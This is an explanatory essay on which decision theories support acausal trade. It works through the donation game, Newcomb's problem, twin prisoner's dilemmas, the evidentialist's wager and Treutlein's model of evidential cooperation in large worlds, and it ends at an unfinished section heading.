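# Which decision theories support acausal trade, and why causal decision theory does not

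## What an acausal deal is, and how each decision theory scores an act

Acausal trade is an exchange of benefits between agents who have no causal contact, in which each acts on what it infers about the other. The agents might live so far apart that no signal can ever pass between them, or in separate branches of a quantum multiverse. Each does something the other would value, expecting the other to do the same, though neither can ever check. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants, and decision theorists disagree about whether such an expectation is a good reason to act.

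The theories disagree because one agent's choice can be good evidence about another's without affecting it. An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best expected causal effects and gives this evidence no weight. An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) gives it full weight, choosing the act with the highest expected utility (the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes) conditional on performing that act. An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT), a newer theory, chooses the output of its own decision procedure that has the best results, counting everything that logically depends on that output, which may include what a copy of the agent does elsewhere.

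### The donation game

Suppose that two isolated agents, A and B, each decide once whether to give. Giving costs the giver 1 unit and brings the other agent 3. Each cares only about its own total, and neither learns the other's choice beforehand. The outcomes for A are these:

| | B gives | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives** | 2 | −1 |
| **A keeps** | 3 | 0 |

B's outcomes are the same with the roles reversed. Both agents prefer ending at 2 to ending at 0, but A ends 1 unit higher by keeping, whatever B does.

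B can benefit A even though nothing passes between them, because an agent can care about things that happen where it will never go, as people care about the suffering of strangers in distant countries. B can then help A by changing B's own surroundings. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, applies this to civilizations scattered through a very large universe. In one of his examples, two agents can each provide something the other wants badly while giving up little. One cares only about reducing suffering but lives where hardly any is left. She can add 1 unit by her own standards, or 100 units by the standards of agents elsewhere who value art, science and happy societies. The other loves art and lives among plenty of it, but also among a great deal of suffering that she could easily relieve.

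Isolation removes most of what makes ordinary trade safe. A cannot propose terms, send a promise or find out whether B kept to the bargain. The Alignment Forum wiki entry *acausal trade* adds that the agents cannot rely on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement.

A has to rely on inference to learn about B. Someone may have told A that B exists, but more often A has to work it out from physics (a large enough universe probably contains many agents) or from its own case. People reason from their own case when they conclude that strangers they have never met have goals and constraints similar to theirs. A may even know B's source code. If A thinks B's existence is only probable, it can scale its effort to that probability.

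Whether a bargain is worth having depends heavily on these beliefs. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gives the condition for a bargain among very many agents: the expected gains from agents with other values must outweigh the expected losses from agents who share one's own values and compromise too. With the donation game's numbers, let a share *q* of all agents have B's values and the rest have A's, and let everyone give. A's values gain 3 for every agent with B's values and lose 1 for every agent with A's values, so the bargain is worth having for A if 3*q* > 1 − *q*, which means *q* must be above a quarter. If A is certain that everyone shares its values, *q* is zero and A has nobody to trade with.

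### Deals by correlation and deals by reciprocity

A correlation-based deal depends on the two agents deciding alike. The simplest example is a donation game in which B is an exact copy of A, faces the same situation and decides deterministically. Either both give or both keep, so the outcomes 3 and −1 cannot occur. Neither agent predicts the other or responds to a prediction; each only needs to know that they reason in the same way. The match need not be perfect. Oesterheld imagines near copies, one of whom has lost a childhood memory or reads the rules of the game in a different typeface, and argues that such differences hardly matter as long as they don't affect the reasoning. The correlation weakens as agents and their circumstances grow less alike, and he doubts that it is often strong between people on Earth.

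In a reciprocity-based deal, B gives if and only if B predicts that A will give. The two agents can then have quite different designs and goals, provided that each can model the other. This can lead to a regress, since A must predict B, whose choice depends on a prediction of A, whose choice depends on a prediction of B. For computer programs that can read each other's code, mathematical proof can sometimes resolve the regress. A program called FairBot searches for a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent cooperates. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes two FairBots on separate computers in separate rooms, printing their answers at the same moment. Neither printout causally affects the other, but one FairBot cannot print "cooperate" while the other prints "defect", because that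 combination is logically incoherent.

In any such bargain, A might back out at the last moment. Under reciprocity, A has reason not to because a good enough predictor would foresee this too and keep its own unit. Under correlation, no one predicts A's choice, so the reason has to be that A's backing out is evidence that B backs out too. Neither reason applies if A knows that B follows CDT. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) calls it foolish to cooperate with a causal decision theorist in these conditions, because the favour would not be returned.

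Writers use "acausal trade" in different senses. Treutlein ties the term to agents who simulate each other, and *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a collection of objections and replies, likewise reserves it mostly for reciprocity. That collection is about evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the proposal that agents in a very large universe benefit each other's values because their decisions are correlated. Oesterheld treats cooperation through correlation as a special case of acausal trade, in which the agents' knowledge already implies that their choices match, so they don't need to model each other. The broad sense, which covers both mechanisms, is convenient here because causal decision theorists have the same objection to both.

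### Newcomb's problem and the twin dilemma

The dispute over such deals comes from two older puzzles. The physicist William Newcomb invented one of them in 1960, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and has put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it forecast that the player would take only that box.

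The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the evidential expected values, in pounds, for a player who is 95% confident in the forecast. Taking one box has an expected value of 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box. A causal decision theorist replies that the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. If *p* is the player's probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth 1,000,000*p* and taking both is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, so a causal decision theorist takes both, whatever *p* is. In a 2020 survey reported in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of professional philosophers chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

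The other puzzle is the prisoner's dilemma played against a copy of oneself. In the textbook's version of the ordinary dilemma, two partners in crime each either confess or stay silent. If both confess, they serve 5 years each, and if both stay silent, they serve 1 year each. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the silent partner serves 8 years. Confessing is better for each prisoner whatever the other does. Now suppose one prisoner is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does. Conditional on silence she expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years, and conditional on confessing she expects 0.8 × 5 = 4 years, so EDT favours silence, while CDT still favours confession. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes the extreme case, the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players run identical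 source code. They know that the code gives them both the same policy, but they can find out what that policy does only by deciding.

The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game can both be given the same structure as Newcomb's problem. If each prisoner can either take $1,000 or leave it, and leaving it gives the partner $1,000,000, then each prisoner faces exactly the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the partner's choice in place of the predictor's. The donation game has the same form with smaller stakes, using 1 unit instead of $1,000 and 3 units instead of $1,000,000. If B is a copy of A, the donation game is a twin dilemma. If B gives only when it predicts that A will give, B is in the predictor's position and A is like the player choosing between the boxes.

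David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter argued that rational players who know that they are all rational and have the same information will reach the same answer, so each should pick the answer that is best if everyone picks it. He named this superrationality. In Oesterheld's simplified retelling, twenty players who cannot communicate each choose between adding $2 to every other player's total and adding $5 to their own. Each gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. Hofstadter ran a game of this type by invitation, mostly among friends and colleagues, and fourteen of the twenty defected. Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, applied the idea to a symmetric, deterministic universe. A traveller walks up to what looks like a gigantic mirror, puts out a hand and touches flesh. The figure opposite is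 his replica, and he wonders whether he has twice the power he had supposed.

Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) contains the fullest treatment of superrationality that Oesterheld knew of. Drescher called it subjunctive reciprocity and used it to justify altruistic behaviour in general. In a 2009 LessWrong post, Wei Dai proposed that an agent should choose without first updating its beliefs on what it observes. In 2017 Oesterheld combined superrationality with the hypothesis that the universe is vast. He called the result multiverse-wide superrationality, and later writers renamed it ECL.

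### The formulas

MacDermott and colleagues classify the theories by how the agent connects its act to the rest of the world and by whether it takes account of what it has observed.

An agent can predict the outcome of an act by conditioning or by intervening. To condition on giving, A supposes it has learned that it gives, and revises all its beliefs to fit, including those about B. To intervene, A supposes that something from outside sets its act to "give". Such an act is no evidence of what sort of agent A is, so A revises only its beliefs about what the act causes. The two methods also call for different data. For conditioning, MacDermott and colleagues suggest observing similar agents in the same predicament and recording what they do and what they get. For intervening, one would assign the choices at random, so that no predictor could foresee them. Among Newcomb players who choose for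 themselves, one-boxers nearly always find the million. If an experimenter assigned the choices at random, one-boxers would find it no more often than two-boxers.

In the donation game the two procedures give different scores. Suppose A is 80% confident that B will choose as A does. Under conditioning, the score is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.4 for giving and 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6 for keeping. If B is an exact copy of A, the scores are 2 and 0. Intervening leaves A's probability that B gives at a fixed value *p*, so the score is 3*p* − 1 for giving and 3*p* for keeping, even if B is an exact copy.

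A functional decision theorist also intervenes, but in a different model of the world. Suppose A and B run the same code, and A imagines changing its own policy, the rule that assigns an act to each thing it might observe. In a physical model, the change affects only what the code produces on A's machine, so B carries on as before. The functional decision theorist instead uses what MacDermott and colleagues call a logical-causal model, in which the change affects what the code produces wherever it runs, so B changes too. In this model, giving to an exact copy scores 2 and keeping scores 0, as under EDT.

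Decision theories also differ in how they treat observations, as transparent Newcomb shows. Both boxes are see-through, and the predictor has put in the million if and only if it forecast that the player would take one box *upon seeing the million there*. Without that last condition, a player could falsify every forecast by resolving to take one box only when the million was missing. An updateful agent takes what it sees as given and picks the best act. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it saw anything. The attraction of being updateless is higher expected winnings. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, MacDermott and colleagues put these at $990,010 for a player committed to taking one box on seeing the million and $11,000 for a player who would take both.

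Combining the three positions on one axis with the two on the other gives six theories. In the formulas below, E is the expected value, U the utility, *d* the act, *o* what the agent has observed and π the policy. The vertical bar means "given", and *do* marks an intervention. Without a qualifier, "EDT" and "CDT" refer to updateful theories, but "FDT" refers to an updateless one.

| Theory | The agent maximises | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin dilemma |
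|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E[U ∣ *d*, *o*] | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | E[U ∣ *do*(*d*), *o*], physical model | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | E[U ∣ *do*(*d*), *o*], logical-causal model | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | E[U ∣ π] | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | E[U ∣ *do*(π)], physical model | one box | one box | defect |
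| FDT | E[U ∣ *do*(π)], logical-causal model | one box | one box | cooperate |

Four of the six theories favour cooperating with a twin, and the two exceptions are causal in the ordinary physical sense. Being updateless makes no difference in the twin dilemma, which contains no observation to ignore. MacDermott and colleagues note that the same holds for a twin version of any game in which each player makes a single unconditional choice. Being updateless does matter in the transparent problem, where an evidential decision theorist who can see the million learns nothing more about it from her own choice, and so takes both boxes.

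An updateless causal reasoner takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem, as its row shows, but this does not mean it would join a reciprocity-based deal. It takes one box because its policy causally affects the predictor's forecast. The predictor may, for example, have scanned the player's brain or studied the player's past. B has not examined A in this way. If B predicts A at all, it does so by reasoning about what an agent like A would do, and changing A's policy cannot physically affect that reasoning. So an updateless causal reasoner can take one box from a predictor who has examined it and still keep its unit in the donation game, whether B is a copy or a forecaster.

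## Why causal decision theory finds nothing to gain

A causal decision theorist keeps her unit in the donation game for the same reason that she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Step by step, the argument is this:

1. A's act has no causal influence on whether B gives.
2. In comparing its options, A should hold fixed whatever its act does not influence.
3. So A should use one probability, *p*, for B's giving, both when it scores giving and when it scores keeping.
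4. Giving then scores 3*p* − 1, and keeping scores 3*p*.
5. So keeping is better by 1, whatever *p* is.

Because A and B are isolated, A's act has no influence on B's, unless A might itself be a simulation that B is running. The theory is causal because it holds fixed whatever the act does not influence. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* uses a Rolex to illustrate how this differs from conditioning on the act. Learning that one owns a Rolex is evidence that one is rich, but buying one makes one poorer.

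A does not need a value for *p*. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, states when causal dominance settles a choice. The agent must be certain that she has no influence over some fact. If the fact holds, she must prefer every outcome of one act to every outcome of the other, and she must have the same preference if it does not hold. Here the fact is that B gives. A prefers keeping in both cases, because it yields 3 rather than 2 if B gives and 0 rather than −1 if B keeps.

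*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, describes a student who would rather not study, whether she passes or fails, and so concludes by dominance that she should not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as independent of studying, when she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. Evidential and causal theorists agree that dominance reasoning requires independence, but evidential theorists require probabilistic independence and causal theorists require causal independence. So an evidential theorist thinks that A repeats the student's mistake whenever B is likely to choose as A does. A causal theorist replies that studying helps the student pass, whereas A's giving does not affect B's choice.

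The same chapter has an argument for the causal side that also applies to the donation game. Suppose A has a friend who can see what B does and wants the best for A. The friend will advise A to keep whether B gives or keeps. A knows this before hearing the advice, so on this argument A should follow it now. An evidential theorist can answer that the advice suits an agent who knows what B does, because for that agent giving would no longer be evidence about B. A drawback of this answer is that, in Newcomb's problem, EDT tells the player to pay the predictor £100,000 *not* to reveal what is in the opaque box.

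### What "no value" means

B's gift is worth 3 to A, and a causal reasoner in A's place hopes for it. She also agrees that A is better off if both give than if both keep. But she denies that A can choose between those two outcomes, because A can only choose whether to give or keep, and that choice doesn't affect what B does. When she says that the deal has no value, she means that taking part adds nothing to what A can expect from B, and that giving leaves A worse off by 1.

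So A can be confident that B will give and still refuse to give. If A assigns probability *p* = 0.99 to B giving, it expects 1.97 from giving and 2.97 from keeping. If B is an exact copy, A's confidence that B will give rises and falls with its confidence that it will give itself. In some problems, shifts like this change what a causal reasoner should do. Fusco discusses one called Death in Damascus. Weeks ago, Death wrote in an appointment book the city where he will collect a traveller, and the traveller thinks the book is almost certainly right. As she leans towards Aleppo, she becomes more confident that Death wrote Aleppo, and Damascus starts to look safer. The donation game has no such reversal. If A leans strongly towards giving, it expects about 2 from giving and 3 from keeping. If it leans strongly towards keeping, it expects about −1 from giving and 0 from keeping.

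If A cares about distant places, B's gift is worth something to A, but this doesn't change the answer either. A's act doesn't affect what happens there, so those places add the same amount to the score of each of A's options.

The result is different if A cares about B's values for their own sake. Suppose A counts each unit that B gains as worth *w* units of its own. Giving then beats keeping by 3*w* − 1 units, so a causal reasoner gives if *w* is above a third. This is charity rather than trade, because A would give no matter what it expected B to do.

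### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Evidential theorists object that causal reasoners would end up richer if their theory were right. In Newcomb's problem, players who take one box mostly leave with a million, while players who take both mostly leave with a thousand. Likewise, pairs of copies who give end with 2 each, while pairs who keep end with nothing.

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), defended two-boxers by arguing that they were never offered a million dollars. Their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose, so $1,000 was the most they could get. The predictor had reserved the million for people who would choose irrationally. The textbook chapter makes a similar point about air travel, where flying business class doesn't make anyone rich, even though people who fly it are richer on average than people who fly economy.

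James Joyce gave a similar reply in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). In his version of Newcomb's problem, quoted in *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018), a psychologist stops someone on the way to the bank on Monday and offers her $1,000. The previous Friday, he paid $1,000,000 into her account if he predicted that she would refuse. Joyce imagines that Rachel accepts and finds no million. She explains that she is not the type the psychologist expects to refuse, so $1,000 was all she could have had. She may wish she were that type and still think she was right to take the money. According to a review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, causal theorists also concede that someone who foresees the problem could rationally make herself a one-boxer before the prediction, if she can.

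Lewis called the dispute a standoff and did not think that his reply should move a one-boxer. He would have liked to show that a predictor can make rational people poor on *any* account of rationality, because then being poor would not show that someone had chosen irrationally. But the obvious argument for this fails. It uses a predictor who convincingly announces that she leaves a million only for players who will choose irrationally by evidential standards. If taking one box is irrational, a player who takes one box can expect a million, which makes it the rational choice. The same contradiction follows if taking both is irrational. If the two choices are tied, she never leaves a million, so taking both is better by $1,000 and they are not tied. An evidential theorist can therefore never be sure, when choosing, that the predictor has reserved the million for irrational players, and can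 consistently keep treating poverty as a sign of error.

Greene notes that evidential theorists face the same taunt in transparent Newcomb, where they usually end up poor too. He says the two sides disagree because they compare different things. If an experimenter held the bank balance fixed and varied only the act, everyone would end up $1,000 richer by accepting the $1,000 than by refusing it. If the experimenter instead varied which decision theory people followed, and let the psychologist predict what each group would do, the followers of a one-boxing theory would end up far richer.

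Both the taunt and the reply apply to an isolated partner. Two causal reasoners who are copies of each other both end with 0 because both reason causally, and each can say that its partner was going to keep anyway. Lewis's complaint about the predictor has less force here, because when B is a copy, nobody has arranged to reward irrationality. But a causal reasoner whose partner happens to give ends with 3, which is more than any giver gets. The results show that it is good to have a partner who gives, which no causal theorist denied, but not that A's giving would have made B give.

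### Betting on the Past

Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), attacks the causal argument with a case in which the causal answer looks much worse than it does in Newcomb's problem. Bob has a slip of paper with a proposition P written on it, and Alice must take one of two bets on P. The proposition is that the past state of the world was such as to cause Alice to take Bet 2. Her winnings and losses, in dollars, are these:

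| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | 10 | −1 |
| **Bet 2** | 1 | −10 |

Alice cannot affect the past, and Bet 1 wins more if P is true and loses less if P is false, so dominance favours Bet 1. But if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1, and if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. She can never win $10 on Bet 1 or lose $10 on Bet 2, just as exact copies playing a donation game can never get the payoffs of 3 and −1. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* calls Bet 1 clearly irrational, which seems right.

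Elga, who is himself attracted to causal decision theory, uses two cases to show that the problem is general. In the first, an agent thinks that D, a deterministic theory of physics, is probably true. She can endorse D by raising her hand or deny it by not raising her hand, and she wants only to be right. Surely she should raise it. In the second, she cares greatly about whether the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand, and she would slightly prefer not to raise it. Causal dominance then favours not raising it, just as it favours taking both boxes.

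Elga proves that no theory can give both answers if it scores an act by its expected value on the supposition that the agent performs it. Let *R* be her probabilities on the supposition that she raises her hand, and *N* those on the supposition that she does not. Endorsing D is better only if *R*(D) > *N*(not D). In the other case, not raising her hand is better no matter how much she cares about H only if *N*(H) ≥ *R*(H). If she raises her hand and D is true, then H is true, so *R*(H) ≥ *R*(D). If she does not raise it and H is true, then D is false, so *N*(not D) ≥ *N*(H). Together, these inequalities give *R*(H) ≥ *R*(D) > *N*(not D) ≥ *N*(H) ≥ *R*(H), which is impossible.

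Causal theorists have several replies. According to Elga, Joyce argued in 2016 that causal dominance does not apply to Betting on the Past because no suitable set of background states is independent of what Alice does. Elga also describes a view, inspired by Cian Dorr, that the past *would* have been different if Alice had chosen differently, so a theory built on such conditionals can favour Bet 2. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2022) offers an account of conditionals on which neither the past nor the laws would have been different. Others revise causal decision theory itself, as in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*. Fusco objects to the premise in Elga's proof that the agent has the same probabilities in both cases. Different prizes give the agent different reasons to raise her hand, so as she deliberates she may become more confident that she will raise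 it in one case than in the other, and her other probabilities shift accordingly.

Whether this matters for an isolated partner depends on how alike the two agents are. *Decision-making under determinism* traces Ahmed's problem to the past and deterministic laws together settling what the agent does, so she cannot hold both fixed and still vary her choice. She can, however, hold fixed what a twin did yesterday and consider either act. If B merely resembles A, or predicts A with some chance of error, all four outcomes of the donation game are possible, and Ahmed's case does not affect the causal argument.

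The case is different when B is an exact, deterministic copy of A. A can't influence B's act, the laws of nature, or the fact that B began in the same state and faces the same situation. Together these entail A's act, so A can't hold them all fixed while considering a different one. A causal theorist can still suppose that if A had kept its unit, it would have differed slightly from B. But she then needs a reason to give up the match between the agents rather than B's act, and the rule "hold fixed whatever you can't influence" no longer supplies one.

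### The evidentialist's wager

These objections, and the charge that a series of bets can lead a causal reasoner into a sure loss, leave room for doubt about CDT even if they don't refute it. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021) that an altruist with only a little doubt about CDT should still usually act as EDT recommends, because much more is at stake if EDT is right.

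A simple way to account for the doubt is to score each act under both theories and weight the scores by one's credence (degree of belief) in each. Suppose A cares only about its own total and B is an exact copy of A. Giving gains 2 under EDT and loses 1 under CDT. If A has credence *c* in EDT and 1 − *c* in CDT, giving is better when 2*c* > 1 − *c*, that is, when *c* is above a third, so a causal theorist with only slight doubts still keeps.

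Suppose that A cares about its values wherever they are at stake. There are 1,000 pairs playing the donation game, each with one agent who has A's values and one who has B's, and all 2,000 agents decide alike. A's giving is evidence that A's values gain 2 in every pair, so the net gain under EDT is 2,000. The net loss under CDT is still 1, because A's act reduces the payoff to A's values by only 1. Giving is better if 2,000*c* > 1 − *c*, which holds when *c*, A's credence in EDT, is above 1/2,001, or about 0.05%. Distant places can therefore change the decision of a reasoner who is slightly unsure of CDT, although they made no difference to one who was certain of it.

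The correlations don't have to be perfect. MacAskill and colleagues use a Newcomb problem with a 99% reliable predictor, in which the transparent box holds one dose of a life-saving drug and the opaque box holds ten doses or none. For a single player, the stakes are 8.8 times as high under EDT as under CDT. A player with 1% credence in EDT would need that ratio to be 11.25 times as high to take one box. With 1,025 similar agents, it would be high enough even if her taking one box made each of them only one percentage point more likely to do the same. For comparison, MacAskill and colleagues cite an estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future human lives.

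This arithmetic assumes that a unit of value under EDT equals a unit under CDT. Such comparisons are notoriously hard between moral theories, which differ on what is valuable. MacAskill and colleagues argue that they are easier here, because EDT and CDT can use the same values and differ only in the probabilities used to weight those values. They deny that this rigs the comparison in EDT's favour. Suppose a donor faces a Newcomb problem with $10,000 for charity in the transparent box and either $20,000 or nothing in the opaque one. An evil twin, whose choice always matches hers, faces the same problem with half the sums and gives his winnings to a cause that undoes the charity's work. The stake under CDT is still $10,000, because her choice doesn't affect his. Under EDT it falls to $4,800, because her choice is evidence of his, and his winnings offset part of hers.

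MacAskill and colleagues argue for hedging between decision theories using a Newcomb problem in which the transparent box is empty. If a player who is 90% confident in CDT takes only the opaque box, she loses nothing by CDT's standards and gains $980,000 in expectation by EDT's. It seems obvious that she should do this, although CDT alone is indifferent between taking one box and taking both. In a study they ran with other colleagues, people were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher for EDT. But they leave open whether one should hedge, because weighing decision theories requires a further decision theory, about which one should presumably also be uncertain, and so on without end.

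The wager has another weak point when a deal is between agents with different values. In the drug example, every similar agent who takes one box saves lives, and the altruist values saving lives anywhere. In the donation game, if fewer than a quarter of the agents have B's values, A's values lose overall when agents generally give. EDT then also recommends keeping, and larger numbers of agents strengthen the case for keeping. The wager also assumes that similar agents outnumber those who tend to choose the opposite. MacAskill and colleagues consider this a standard inductive inference and add that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence.

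Acting on a threshold as low as 1/2,001 is open to the objection that it is a Pascal's mugging. In a Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises an astronomical reward for a small payment, and someone who multiplies the reward by its tiny probability feels bound to pay. With a trillion pairs of agents instead of a thousand, the threshold falls to about one in two trillion. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* accepts the objection against anyone who is almost certain of CDT and cooperates only because of the wager, but denies that such certainty is justified. This reply seems right but limited. At 10% credence in EDT, five pairs are enough to favour giving, and 10% is too high for the objection to apply. But someone who has weighed the arguments and is still almost certain of CDT has no reason here to give.

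The same collection considers people who accept evidential reasoning but think their choice has only a small chance of making a difference to what any given agent does. If those chances are largely independent and the population is very large, the choice is nearly certain to make a difference to many agents. Similarly, if each of a million balls in a box has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains some blue balls. If the chances are perfectly correlated, the choice most likely makes no difference to anyone, and the worry about mugging applies again.

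## Evidential decision theory's case for giving

An evidential decision theorist gives in the donation game if her giving is strong enough evidence that B gives too. Conditional on giving, A expects 3 × P(B gives ∣ A gives) − 1. Conditional on keeping, A expects 3 × P(B gives ∣ A keeps). So giving scores higher if

P(B gives ∣ A gives) − P(B gives ∣ A keeps) > 1/3.

The left-hand side is the shift in B's probability of giving. The threshold of a third is what A loses by giving divided by what A gains from B's gift, so it falls if A loses less or gains more. If A is 80% confident that B will choose as A does, the shift is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so A gives. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* works through the same game in dollars. With a shift of 0.5, each player expects to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by cooperating.

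A should decide by how much giving raises the probability that B gives, and A's overall confidence that B will give is irrelevant. If B gives with probability 0.95 when A gives and 0.90 when A keeps, A should keep. If the two probabilities are 0.40 and 0.02, A should give, even though B will probably keep. A causal decision theorist uses the same probability that B gives when scoring both options, so for her the difference is always zero.

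### Deals with a predictor

In a reciprocity-based deal, where B's act follows its prediction of A's, suppose the prediction is right with probability *r*, whichever act A chooses. Then B gives with probability *r* if A gives and 1 − *r* if A keeps, so the shift is 2*r* − 1. This exceeds the one-third threshold when *r* is above 2/3. In Newcomb's problem the threshold is only 1,000/1,000,000, so an evidential player takes one box when *r* is above 0.5005. The donation game needs a much better predictor because the recipient gains only three times what the giver gives up.

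B has to be accurate about both giving and keeping. If B always predicts giving, it is right about every giver but wrong about every keeper, so the shift is zero and A should keep. If B is right about givers with probability *r* and about keepers with probability *s*, the shift is *r* + *s* − 1, and A should give if *r* + *s* is above 4/3.

This calculation covers only A's side of the deal. B loses 1 whenever it gives, so B needs its own reason to reward predicted giving, such as expecting that A is predicting B in the same way.

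*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* observes that agents who trade by reciprocity usually want to verify that their partner is cooperating, whereas agents who rely on correlation do not. It tentatively suggests that the two kinds of trader want different information. The formula supports this. Learning how well B predicts can raise A's estimate of *r*. But if A learns what B does, A's own act is no longer evidence about B's, so the probability of B's act is the same in both scores.

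### Many weak correlations

Suppose that 1,000 distant agents can each confer 3 on A's values, and that A's giving raises each one's probability of giving by 0.001. One such agent adds only 0.003 to the expected value of giving, far less than the 1 that A loses by giving. Together they add 1,000 × 0.001 × 3 = 3. In general, A should give if the increases in probability add up to more than 1/3, so 334 such agents are enough.

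There may be far more than 334. According to *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, the universe is probably much larger than the part we can observe, and may be infinite.

EDT gives the same score whether these small chances are independent or the agents all act alike, though someone averse to risk would care about the difference. A commenter on *ECL potential objections and FAQ* notes that having many agents removes only part of the risk. Agents who decide alike will tend to share biases, and the same obstacles may defeat their projects everywhere. One would have to calculate the expected value for each way these shared factors might turn out, then combine the results.

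The sum also omits that some of the agents whose decisions match A's will share A's values, and that each gift they make is a loss of 1 by those values.

### Treutlein's model

Treutlein includes these losses by sorting agents into types. A type consists of an agent's values and its situation, and a strategy α assigns an action to every type. Among *n* agents, the expected utility of α for an agent of type *t* is

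EU(*t*; α) = *u*(*t*, *t*; α) + (*n* − 1) × Σ *p*(*t*′ ∣ *t*) × *u*(*t*′, *t*; α).

Here *u*(*t*′, *t*; α) is the utility an agent of type *t*′ produces for type *t*, and *p*(*t*′ ∣ *t*) is the probability an agent of type *t* assigns to any other agent being of type *t*′. The sum runs over all types, including *t*. The term before the sum is the utility the agent's own action produces for its own values.

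In a donation game with 1,001 agents, suppose A thinks 40% of the others have B's values and the rest have A's. If everyone keeps, A's values gain nothing. If everyone gives, each agent with B's values adds 3 units to A's values and each agent with A's values subtracts 1, so A's values gain −1 + 1,000 × (0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1) = 599. If only 20% have B's values, A's values lose 201. The unit A gives up hardly affects either result, and A can ignore it if the population is large enough.

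A compromise β is then better than α for type *t* if

Σ *p*(*t*′ ∣ *t*) × [*u*(*t*′, *t*; β) − *u*(*t*′, *t*; α)] > *p*(*t* ∣ *t*) × [*u*(*t*, *t*; α) − *u*(*t*, *t*; β)],

where the sum now runs over the other types only. The left-hand side is the expected gain from agents with other values, and the right-hand side is the expected loss from like-minded agents who compromise. With the donation game's numbers, this gives the threshold of a quarter derived earlier.

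An agent forms these probabilities after taking account of its own type, so A and B may disagree about them. Suppose each takes its own existence as evidence that its type is common, and thinks that 80% of agents share its values. Each then thinks too few agents have the other's values for the bargain to be worthwhile, although both would want it if they agreed that the split was even. Treutlein describes differences of belief as a tax on trade.

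The model also assumes that a type's utility is a sum of contributions from separate agents. This fits someone who wants to maximize total well-being in the universe, but not someone who wants to maximize average well-being, because the value of adding a happy person then depends on how well off everyone else is.

Treutlein also examines how quickly the gains shrink as agents become less confident that the other type exists. In his example, two types have equal resources, which they can invest in either type's values with diminishing returns. Suppose returns follow a square root, each agent has one unit of resources, and each assigns probability *w* to any other agent's being of the other type. If everyone invests a share *x* in the other type's values, each type expects (1 − *w*)√(1 − *x*) + *w*√*x* per agent. At *w* = 1/2 the best share is a half, and trade raises expected utility by 41%.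 At *w* = 1/4 the best share is only a tenth, and trade raises expected utility by about 5%. The gains shrink because each agent invests less in the other type's values and also expects fewer partners to invest in its own. Treutlein calls this effect "double decrease", a name from earlier work by Stuart Armstrong. With logarithmic returns, which diminish faster, the gains from trade are larger and fall more slowly.

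### Dependency equilibria

Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In the two-agent donation game, the only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to keep, because the definition holds B's strategy fixed while A considers a change. An evidential theorist rejects holding B's strategy fixed when A's choice is evidence about B's.

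In 2007, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed an alternative called the dependency equilibrium. It is a joint probability distribution over all players' actions in which every action a player might take maximizes that player's expected utility, conditional on taking it. The players' actions can depend on each other in this distribution.

Suppose agents A and B are both nearly certain that both will give, and the small remaining probability, ε, is that both will keep. Each agent then expects 2 conditional on giving and 0 conditional on keeping. Giving remains better however small ε becomes, and in the limit both agents give for certain. ε must start above zero because a probability conditional on keeping is undefined if A is already certain to give.

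Both agents keeping is also a dependency equilibrium, because each does best to keep if their actions are independent. Treutlein proves that any dependency equilibrium with independent actions is a Nash equilibrium in his model. He also extends a theorem of Spohn's to show that an outcome is a dependency equilibrium if it makes some agents better off than they are in a Nash equilibrium and none worse off.

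The theorem shows that cooperation can be consistent with every agent maximising conditional expected utility. It gives A no reason to believe that A's and B's choices are actually linked, because the link is part of the distribution the theorem describes. Since so many outcomes are consistent with this maximising, the agents still have to settle on one.

### Settling on the same deal

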